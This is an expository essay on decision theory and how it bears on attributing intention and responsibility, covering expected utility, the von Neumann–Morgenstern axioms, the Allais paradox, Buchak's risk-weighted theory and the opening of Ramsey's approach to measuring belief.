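# Decision theory and the attribution of intention and responsibility

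## What decision theory describes, and what intention and responsibility mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. An agent is usually a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) counts any entity that can deliberate and act. The core of decision theory is expected utility theory, a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. An observer can also use the same mathematics in reverse, to infer something about what an agent believes and wants from what she chooses. This makes the theory relevant to the ideas of intention and responsibility in ethics and law, because people who judge an act usually want to know what the agent believed and wanted when she did it. How much the theory can help them is an open question.

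### One decision in a table

A woman going for a walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She likes to have her hands free, hates getting wet, and does not know whether it will rain. Decision theorists set out such a choice in a table, with a row for each thing she can do and a column for each way the world may turn out.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | dry, hands free: 10 | soaked: 0 |
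| Walk with umbrella | dry, hands full: 7 | dry, hands full: 7 |

The rows are acts, and the columns are states, which are features of the world that she cannot control and is unsure about. Each cell holds the outcome of that row's act in that column's state. An outcome has to include everything she cares about. If carrying an umbrella under a blue sky embarrassed her, the lower left cell would need a smaller number than the lower right.

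The numbers are utilities, which express how desirable each outcome is to her. They are based on her preferences. In the weak sense that decision theorists use, she prefers one option to another when she considers it at least as desirable. If she considers each at least as desirable as the other, she is indifferent between them. Utilities also show how far apart outcomes are in desirability. The 7 means that a walk with the umbrella is seven tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Her decisions would be the same if we doubled every number in the table and added 5, which gives 25, 5 and 19.

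What remains is how likely she thinks rain is. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the state that leads to it, and adds up the results:

$$EU(\text{act}) = \sum_i P(s_i)\cdot u(\text{outcome of the act in state } s_i)$$

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.2. Going without the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Carrying it has a utility of 7 whatever the weather, so she should leave it at home. If her credence in rain is 0.4, going without has an expected utility of only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should carry it. For a credence *p* in rain, going without has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), which equals 7 when *p* is 0.3. She is indifferent at that credence and should take the umbrella at any higher one.

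This is a modest standard of rationality. If the walker sees black clouds, keeps her credence in rain at 0.2 and leaves the umbrella behind, she has still followed the rule, because it concerns only how her attitudes fit together. It doesn't assess whether her beliefs suit the evidence or whether her desires are decent, so even a murderer can maximise expected utility. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak connects this neutrality about desires with David Hume, who held that a desire cannot be contrary to reason, although a person can go wrong by choosing means that will not serve her ends.

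### Where the probabilities come from

A probability such as the walker's 0.2 can come with the problem or from the agent's own judgement. A person who buys one of a hundred raffle tickets knows her chance of winning, and economists call this choice under risk. When the agent has to rely on her own judgement, they call it choice under uncertainty. The terms go back to Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, which used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure, by calculation or from the record of past cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot measure, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with similar ones.

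People make most ordinary decisions under uncertainty, even when they have figures to consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust the people who collected them and whether the figures apply to this mountain today.

Knight thought that the distinction made little difference to someone facing a single decision. She turns her opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and feels about it as she would about any other odds. The distinction matters when cases can be pooled, because anyone who knows how outcomes are distributed across a large group of cases can combine them and remove most of the uncertainty. Knight then qualified his claim about single decisions, since hardly any intelligent person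 treats a decision as wholly isolated, unless perhaps her life or her whole fortune depends on it.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters more to an observer interpreting a choice than Knight's remark suggests. Under risk, the odds are public, so if the agent accepts them, the observer only has to infer her utilities. Under uncertainty, the observer has to infer both her credences and her utilities from the same choice. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or she may not much mind getting wet.

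### Three uses of the theory

So far we have used the table to work out what the walker should choose. Buchak calls this the normative use of decision theory. A person can use it to decide what to do, and an observer can use it to judge whether she chose rationally. In the interpretive use, the observer starts from the person's choices, assumes that she is more or less rational, and infers her beliefs and desires. Those who use decision theory descriptively are mostly psychologists and behavioural economists, who want to model what people actually choose, rational or not.

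Buchak's umbrella example shows how differently normative, interpretive and descriptive theorists treat the same lapse. A woman generally takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 per cent. If she trusts the forecast, and getting soaked has a utility of 0 and staying dry with free hands a utility of 10, then switching at 50 per cent implies that walking with an umbrella has a utility of 5. One day she feels almost certain that it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home. A normative theorist will say that she chose badly. An interpretive theorist will still hold, based on her other choices, that she dislikes getting wet much more than carrying things, and will attribute this choice to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. A descriptive theorist will include the lapse in the model if she makes it predictably.

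Psychologists have found predictable lapses of that sort. Buchak cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people led to expect $2,000 treat any smaller sum as a loss. The expectation may distort their choices without changing their underlying desires, in which case an interpreter can correct for it. But if people have no stable desires independent of how the options are presented, an interpreter has nothing to recover. Buchak leaves both possibilities open, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide between them from the choices alone.

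Theorists also disagree about what a preference is. Economists who hold the theory of revealed preference treat it as only a pattern of choices or of dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the pattern. The difference may seem minor for a person, who plainly makes judgements, but it matters more for a firm or a computer program. A firm or program that chooses consistently enough already has preferences if they are patterns of choice, but if they are judgements, someone still has to show that it makes any.

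### Intended outcomes and side effects

A man drills into his living-room wall on a Sunday morning to put up a shelf, knowing that the noise will wake his neighbour. The shelf is his end and the hole is his means. Both are intended outcomes, meaning that he acts in order to bring them about. The neighbour's waking is a side effect, which he foresees but does not act in order to bring about. If the neighbour slept through the noise, the man's plan would not have failed. A man across the street makes the same noise with the same foresight, but he drills in order to wake a neighbour he dislikes. His plan fails if that neighbour stays asleep.

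Utilities do not separate the results people intend from the ones they merely put up with, because someone can like a result without intending it. Suppose the man with the shelf is rather pleased at the thought of waking his neighbour. The waking then adds to the utility of drilling, just as it does across the street, but he is still drilling for the sake of the shelf. Expected utility is a single sum that includes everything the agent cares about, and an ordinary decision table does not show which of the entries he is acting for.

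Much moral argument depends on the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, which decision theory does not mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the doctrine as holding that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The entry traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that he does not intend the death. Someone who rejects the doctrine can still use the distinction, because it describes a difference between states of mind, whether or not that difference matters morally.

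Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that we use the word "intention" to describe both what people do and what goes on in their minds. Someone may start a car intentionally, and may also intend to start it. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related, and about whether an intention is anything more than a belief and a desire.

### One accident and four questions

"Responsible" is an even looser word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of it, using a story about a drunken sea captain that *Hart on Responsibility* quotes. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because of his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. He was also rumoured to be insane, which raises the question of whether he had the capacity to be responsible for anything. Hart's fourth sense is liability.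 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also sets aside the sense in which a child is "very responsible", meaning sensible and reliable. The sense that matters for blame is being responsible for some particular thing, such as an act or a harm.

Even that sense has more than one meaning. Suppose the brakes on a bakery's delivery van fail on a hill, and the van runs into a market stall and breaks the stallholder's leg. The driver had no reason to suspect the brakes. The bakery's mechanic had seen that morning that a brake line was worn, but passed the van as fit because he wanted to go home an hour early. The owner had hired both carefully and insisted on regular checks.

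The driver helped to cause the injury by driving the van down the hill, but that settles very little about whether she is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. Although he caused the explosion, his ignorance gives him a defence. Very young children also cause harm, but people generally think they lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

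The mechanic's case is different because his choice reveals something about him. Philosophers call this attributability, an idea that owes much to Gary Watson. As Levy describes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is responsible in this sense if her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Passing the van expressed how the mechanic weighed a stranger's safety against an hour of his own time, while the driver's trip down the hill expressed no such attitude to the stallholder.

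Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which it is fair to blame an agent, sanction him or demand an answer from him. On the facts so far, the mechanic is accountable as well. But suppose he grew up in conditions so brutal that he could hardly have learned to take other people's safety seriously. The choice is still his and still shows what he values. Watson thought that this kind of blame should perhaps soften in such a case, because it exposes a person to demands and adverse treatment, which raise questions of fairness that merely describing his values does not. Attributionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, do not accept this separation. They hold that if an act reflects the agent's own judgement, others may blame him for it without any further condition.

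The owner did not cause the crash through carelessness, and she showed no disregard for the stallholder. She may still have to pay, because many legal systems make employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. This legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty is called liability, and it can exist without moral fault.

Blaming the mechanic for the broken leg, and not just for skipping the repair, requires a further step. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes the principle that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if the relevant conditions on knowledge hold. Those conditions concern what the agent foresaw, or could and should have foreseen. The mechanic meets them because he knew about the brake line. This step can be challenged because it was a matter of luck whether the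 brakes failed on the hill or in the yard. Some philosophers conclude that people are to blame only for what they will, not for what follows from it.

### The question

The mechanic's decision fits into a table of the same shape as the walker's. Suppose that passing the van and going home early is worth 10 to him if the brake line holds and 0 if it fails and someone gets hurt, and that staying to replace the line is worth 9 either way. His credence that it will fail is 0.05. Passing the van then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, which is more than 9. He maximised expected utility, and he did not intend the crash, which was neither his end nor a means to his free hour. He is still to blame, partly because he treats a stranger's injury, a loss of 10, as only ten times as bad as the loss of an hour, which is 1. He may also be at fault for the credence of 0.05, if he talked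 himself into it.

The driver was presumably maximising expected utility too when she set out that morning, and nobody would blame her for that, so the description fits the blameless and the blameworthy alike. The conditions for meeting it are also fairly weak. Representation theorems show that we can describe any agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences obey certain axioms, and none of those axioms concerns intention or fault.

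The bakery accident suggests that describing an agent's conduct as maximising expected utility is not enough to show that the agent intended what it did and is responsible for it. A harder question is whether a fuller account of the agent's credences and utilities would be enough, or whether intention and responsibility require something that no such account contains.

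## From 1654: choosing when the chances are known

The woman with the umbrella had to judge for herself how likely rain was. Decision theory began with gambling, where the coin or the dice fix the chances and the gambler only has to decide what a chance of winning is worth.

### From money to utility

In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat corresponded about how gamblers should divide the pot if they have to stop before their game is over. Suppose two players have each put in $50, the first to win three tosses of a fair coin takes the whole $100, and they stop when one of them leads by two tosses to one. If they had played on, the leader would have had a 1/2 chance of winning on the next toss, and if she had lost it, the score would have been level and she would still have had a 1/2 chance of winning the game. Her chance of winning was therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2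 = 3/4. Pascal proposed that each player take the expected value of her position, which for the leader is 3/4 of $100, or $75.

The rule extends to any gamble with money prizes. If a gamble pays $x_i$ dollars with probability $p_i$, its expected value is $\sum_i p_i x_i$, and a person should prefer the gamble with the higher expected value. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak mentions two attractions of the rule. Over many repetitions, a gamble's average winnings settle near its expected value. And a player who can leave with the expected value of her position has no reason to care whether the game continues.

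Nicolas Bernoulli found a game that makes trouble for the rule, now known as the St Petersburg lottery. The bank tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds 50 cents to the expected value:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 4+\dots=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\dots=\infty$$

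Anyone who chooses by expected money should give up any sum, however large, for a single play, but most people think the game is worth far less. The rule also fails in more ordinary cases. It allows someone to stake her last dollar on an even chance of $2, even when losing means she will not eat. It also rules out preferring $100 to a coin flip between $50 and $150, though people with that preference don't seem irrational.

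Daniel Bernoulli, writing in 1738, and Gabriel Cramer each saw that an extra dollar brings less satisfaction the more dollars a person already has. They concluded that a person should maximise the expected utility of her money. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a total fortune is its logarithm, so doubling a fortune adds the same utility whether it starts at $1,000 or at $1 million.

Bernoulli's logarithm solves all three problems. A person with a fortune of $500 should pay at most about $5.50 to play the St Petersburg lottery, and one with $500,000 a little over $10. Nobody should stake her last dollar, because the logarithm falls without limit as a fortune approaches zero. To someone with no other money, the coin-flip between $50 and $150 is worth only √(50 × 150), about $87.

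Logarithmic utility only partly solves the problem of the St Petersburg lottery, though. If the prizes are $2, $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms double at every step and the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit has this problem for some series of prizes.

Bernoulli also assumed that everyone has the same utility function. But some people care more about money than others, and most decisions involve things that have no price. A natural alternative is for each person to maximise her own expected utility, for outcomes of any kind. This requires knowing what her utilities are, and as Buchak points out, people may not be able to discover them by introspection.

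### Measuring desire with lotteries

A ranking of outcomes does not contain enough information for weighing risks. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order, called ordinal utilities, represent that ranking equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two coin-flips, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first. But if the numbers only express an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10, and then the second has the higher average.

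Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances. Offer the traveller a choice between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff is tiny, she will presumably take Bangkok. If it is nearly 1, she will take the lottery. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, and in the encyclopedia's example that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok must have

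$$u(\text{Bangkok})=\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot 1=\tfrac34$$

If she had been indifferent at a 1/10 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have been only slightly better than Amsterdam for her, since that small chance would have made up the difference.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary here too. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus 1.

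This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which Bernoulli's critics might dispute. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from four conditions on her preferences. Here $A \preceq B$ means that she considers $B$ at least as desirable as $A$, $A \prec B$ that she strictly prefers $B$, and $A \sim B$ that she is indifferent. The lottery $\{pA, (1-p)B\}$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $B$, where $A$ and $B$ can be outcomes or further lotteries.

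- **Completeness.** She can compare any two options: $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$.
- **Transitivity.** Her comparisons line up: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
- **Continuity.** Some gamble between a better and a worse option matches any option that lies between them: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, there is a probability $p$ such that $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change it: for any $C$ and any $p$ above 0, $A \preceq B$ exactly when $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$.

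The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries. It states that her preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any two lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \preceq M \iff \sum_k p_k\,u(L_k)\;\le\;\sum_k q_k\,u(M_k)$$

where $L$ gives outcome $L_k$ with probability $p_k$, and $M$ gives outcome $M_k$ with probability $q_k$. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that any other function that does the job has the form $u' = a\,u + b$, with $a$ greater than zero. The step from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5 was the case where $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 1.

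The holidays show why the theorem holds. Suppose the traveller has to value a coin-flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam matches Bangkok, and we know it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Independence allows us to put that lottery in Bangkok's place without changing how she ranks the coin-flip. She now has a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. We can reduce every lottery over the three cities to a single chance of Cardiff in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the larger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. (The reduction assumes that she cares only about the final probabilities and not about how many stages the draw has.)

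Bernoulli started from the satisfaction that money brings and worked out what people should choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed this by working out utilities from preferences. Some philosophers, whom Buchak calls constructivists, conclude that preferences define utility. Others think that preferences only reveal the strength of an existing desire. The theorem is compatible with both views. It also doesn't require the traveller to do any arithmetic, so saying that she maximises expected utility doesn't describe how she made up her mind.

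### Completeness, continuity and other people's utilities

Completeness is easier to accept for investment portfolios than for everything a person might care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If preferences are judgements, a person may not have judged which is better. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

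Continuity seems to fail when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people would say that no risk of death is worth taking for $10, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small chance that a car will kill them. This is a good reply to people who overstate how cautious they are, but it does not show that everyone who refuses such gambles is confused. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches have defended a theory without continuity to make the precautionary principle exact, so that avoiding a catastrophe takes priority over any ordinary gain. H. Orri Stefánsson has objected that such a theory reacts too strongly to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health.

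Even where all four axioms hold, we cannot compare the resulting utilities between people. Suppose two travellers are both indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Both get utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and they would make the same choices between lotteries over these cities. Yet one may see Amsterdam as hell and Cardiff as a dream come true, while the other is gloomy and sees the three cities as ranging from bad to quite bad. Because we set the zero and the unit separately for each traveller, we cannot use the numbers to tell whether sending one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok does more good than the reverse.

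The same goes for the bakery's mechanic. Nobody can subtract his utilities from the stallholder's to find out whether his free hour was worth the broken leg, so anyone who says he weighed the two unfairly needs another standard of comparison.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that utilities of this kind could still support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that even if he had shown that overall good is a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he had not connected those utilities with well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* by denying that well-being has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. If she is right, there is one less obstacle to treating these utilities as amounts of well-being, but we would still have to decide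 how much one person's unit counts against another's.

### Money pumps

Some cases tempt people to break transitivity, even though it looks like the safest of the axioms. Someone comparing cars may attend to whatever stands out in each pair. She prefers car B to car A because B is faster, and car C to car B because C is safer. But when she sees A and C side by side, A's beauty stands out, so she prefers A to C, which makes her preferences circular.

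The usual argument against such preferences imagines a dealer who exploits them. She owns car A.

1. The dealer offers her B in exchange for A. She prefers B, so she accepts.
2. He offers her C in exchange for B, and she accepts again.
3. He offers her A in exchange for C and $50. She prefers A to C by enough to pay, and accepts.

She has the car she started with and $50 less. She is worse off by her own standards, although every trade suited her preferences, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Decision theorists call this a money pump and conclude that preferences which allow it are irrational.

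She might, however, know in advance that the dealer will make all three offers. She can then reason backwards from the last one. Once she has C, she will pay $50 to get A back, so at the second offer she is really choosing between keeping B and ending up with A and $50 less. She prefers B to A even without the loss, so she refuses to trade. She knows this at the first offer, so she swaps A for B and ends with B and all her money. Decision theorists call a chooser who plans this way sophisticated. The simple pump works only on what they call a naive chooser, who takes each path as if she could later do whatever she now likes best. Johan Gustafsson has published several revisions of money-pump arguments since 2010, so refuting this version doesn't settle the matter.

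Larry Temkin rejects the conclusion more directly. If different considerations are relevant to different comparisons, he sees no reason why "better than" should be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, and that the desirability of a fully described option cannot change just because it is compared with a different option. If the comparison changes what the buyer cares about, the description should include it, so that "A, chosen over the safer C" and "A, given up for the faster B" count as different options. But under those descriptions her preferences are no longer cyclic, and she may still pay $50 on every round. Broome's defence of transitivity therefore weakens the money pump as an argument for it.

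### The Allais paradox

Independence has been disputed more than the other axioms because ordinary people violate it in a simple experiment. The French economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
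| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they would rather have $2400 for certain than take any risk of winning nothing. The same people choose L3 over L4. They will probably win nothing either way, so a better prize seems worth a slightly larger chance of winning nothing.

No utility function can fit both choices. Take the expected utilities, and subtract the last column from both sides of each comparison:

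$$L_2 \text{ over } L_1:\quad 0.34\,u(2400) \;>\; 0.01\,u(0)+0.33\,u(2500)$$
$$L_3 \text{ over } L_4:\quad 0.34\,u(2400) \;<\; 0.01\,u(0)+0.33\,u(2500)$$

The two lines contradict each other whatever the utilities are. It makes no difference how much the person dislikes winning nothing or how quickly she tires of money. The table shows where independence comes in. In each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery she picks, and without that column L1 is the same as L3 and L2 the same as L4. If the shared column should not affect her choice, she has to choose the safe lottery both times or the risky one both times. (The sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage extends this reasoning to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities.)

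One reply is that the table misdescribes the prizes. A person who picks L1 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain $2400, and she will regret it. With L3 she would probably have won nothing anyway. If winning nothing feels different to her in the two cases, then the first line of algebra should contain the utility of nothing-with-regret and the second the utility of plain nothing, and the contradiction disappears.

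The regret has to be fairly strong. If her utilities are just dollars, the first line holds only if 816 exceeds 825 plus a hundredth of the utility of nothing-with-regret, so that outcome must be worse for her than losing $900. That is possible, but someone with the Allais preferences might sincerely say she would feel no such regret. In Richard Bradley and Stefánsson's version of this reply, which does not rely on a feeling, the desirability of winning nothing can depend on what she would have won had she chosen otherwise.

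The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two worries about this reply. If we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone breaks an axiom, the axioms may rule out nothing. The reply also requires people to have preferences about impossible things. The theorem needs a person to rank lotteries with any outcome as a prize, so she must rank some in which she could win "$0, with regret at refusing a certain $2400" even though nobody ever offered her $2400.

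Others hold that people with the Allais preferences are making a mistake. If one of tickets 35 to 100 comes up, the choice made no difference. If any other ticket comes up, the decision was the same in both pairs. It is hard to find fault with either step. Yet people who have followed the argument often feel that it leaves out the one thing they cared about, which was having the $2400 for certain. Certainty is a property of L2 as a whole, so you can't see it by looking at the tickets one group at a time.

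### Buchak's risk function

Some theorists therefore change the theory. Allais proposed adding terms to expected utility for how spread out and how lopsided a lottery's utilities are. The best-known recent proposal in philosophy is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*.

Buchak's case for it begins with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin-flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Buchak points out in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that expected utility theory has to give both the same kind of utility function, one on which additional money matters less and less. That fits Alice but seems to misdescribe Bob.

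The economist Matthew Rabin showed how much that assumption can distort. Suppose a person would turn down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, its utility must shrink by at least an eleventh over every $210. At that rate, even unlimited winnings add only a limited amount of utility. Rabin proved that she must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anybody would do.

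Buchak gives each person a risk function $r$ alongside her credences and utilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, start with the utility of the worse one, $u(x_1)$, and add the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability $p$:

$$REU = u(x_1)+r(p)\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)]$$

With more outcomes, order them from worst to best and add each further step up in the same way:

$$REU = u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})]$$

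The function $r$ never decreases, and it runs from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is convex, meaning that its curve gets steeper as $p$ rises, the person gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability and is risk-averse in the way Bob is.

Take utilities equal to dollars and $r(p)=p^{1.2}$, and apply the formula to the four lotteries. L1 pays at least $0 for certain, at least $2400 with probability 0.99, and $2500 with probability 0.33.

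$$REU(L_1)=0.99^{1.2}\cdot 2400+0.33^{1.2}\cdot 100\approx 2398$$
$$REU(L_2)=2400$$
$$REU(L_3)=0.33^{1.2}\cdot 2500\approx 661$$
$$REU(L_4)=0.34^{1.2}\cdot 2400\approx 658$$

She prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as Allais's subjects do. In both pairs, the riskier lottery offers an extra $100 with probability 0.33, which is worth about $26.40 to her, but its chance of paying at least $2400 is 0.01 lower. Avoiding that reduction is worth about $28.80 to her in the first pair, where the chance falls from 1 to 0.99, and about $23.10 in the second, where it falls from 0.34 to 0.33. Not every convex risk function gives this result. With $r(p)=p^2$ and the same utilities, she would choose the safer lottery in both pairs.

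The same function deals with both Bob's choice and Rabin's result. If Bob's risk function is $p^{1.2}$, a coin-flip between nothing and $100 is worth about $43.50 to him, so he takes the $50. He would refuse a coin-flip that risked $100 to gain $110, but he would accept one that risked $1,000 to gain anything more than about $1,300.

Buchak holds that someone's risk function measures how they go about getting what they want when they can't be sure of getting it. It is neither a belief nor a desire, so it is separate from how likely they think a bad outcome is and how much they would dislike it. Buchak thinks that rationality leaves it up to them, as it does their desires. If so, credences and utilities do not fully explain a choice. For the mechanic, passing the van had an expected utility of 9.5, against 9 for staying late. A second mechanic could have the same credences and utilities, agreeing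 about the danger and caring equally about the stallholder, but have a risk function of $p^3$. Passing the van is then worth only 0.95³ × 10, about 8.6, to him, so he stays to replace the line.

### Objections and a rival

The Allais preferences can lead a person to refuse free information. Take the person with $r(p)=p^{1.2}$, who is about to choose L2 over L1. A friend who has seen the ticket offers to tell her whether its number is 34 or lower. If it is higher, she gets $2400 whatever she does. If it is 34 or lower, she will face a choice between $2400 and a 33/34 chance of $2500. She will value that gamble at (33/34)^1.2 × 2500, about $2412, and take it. Listening to the friend therefore amounts to choosing L1, which is worth about $2 less to her than L2. She should refuse to listen, and should even pay a dollar not to be told.

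An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to do that. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of her decision if she updates her credences in the standard way. Buchak's defender can answer that the person is protecting herself from a later choice she now thinks too risky. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because he knew he would want to stay with the sirens once he heard them. Most people think he chose wisely. Her case differs because she expects only to learn something true, whereas he expected the song to corrupt his judgement.

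Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the orthodox theory in a different way, arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. If he is right, we cannot decide between the theories from the Allais preferences alone, and the dispute is about what explains a choice. Two observers may both correctly predict what Bob does next, even if one says that he puts a low value on ending up with nothing after refusing $50 and the other says that he values each extra dollar equally but is cautious about risk.

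It is also doubtful whether one risk function can cover everything a person does, a question Armendt takes up in *On Risk and Rationality*. Williamson and Bottomley (2024) object in *Rational risk-aversion* that both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory require risk to matter in the same way for loose change as for millions of dollars. If Bob's utility equals his dollars, for instance, he has to value a coin-flip for $1 at about 44 cents and one for $1 million at about $435,000, the same fraction of the prize.

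Williamson and Bottomley's other objection concerns an axiom called betweenness. If someone is indifferent between two options, betweenness requires her to be equally happy to let chance pick one. Buchak's theory violates this axiom. For a person with $r(p)=p^2$ and utilities equal to dollars, a coin-flip between nothing and $100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25, so she is indifferent between the coin-flip and $25 in cash. If another coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100, which is worth 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = $18.75. She would therefore pay $6 to avoid letting a coin choose between two options she values equally.

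They favour weighted-linear utility theory instead. It gives each outcome a weight $w$ that depends on how good the outcome is, and values a lottery at the weighted average of its utilities:

$$V=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)\,u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)}$$

If two lotteries have the same weighted average, any mixture of them has it too, so betweenness holds. The weights also allow the Allais preferences for L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. If utilities are again dollars, and winning nothing has a weight of 2 and every other prize a weight of 1, then L1 is worth about $2385 against $2400 for L2, and L3 about $494 against $492 for L4. The weights can vary little among small prizes and a great deal among large ones, so a person can be relaxed about small sums and careful with her savings.

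Whether this is an improvement depends on how compelling betweenness is. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports experiments, fits data from nine studies, and finds that violations of the axiom are widespread. Williamson and Bottomley can answer that they are describing how people should choose, so a violation can be common and still be a mistake. Defenders of independence gave the same answer to Allais.

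## From 1926: choosing when the chances are not known

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured a person's utilities with lotteries whose odds she knew. When she doesn't know the odds, an observer has to work out the person's credences as well as her utilities. Frank Ramsey described a way to do both in 1926, eighteen years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### Measuring belief with bets

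The familiar way to measure how strongly someone believes that an event will happen is to ask what odds she thinks are fair. If she would take either side of a bet in which one person stakes $3 on the event and the other stakes $1 against it, her credence is 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. This works only if each dollar is worth the same to her and she doesn't care about the event itself. A football fan, for example, may bet against her own team for some consolation if it loses.

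Ramsey therefore measured utilities before credences. According to *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, he looked for an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth does not matter to the agent. The agent also had to think the proposition as likely to be true as false.

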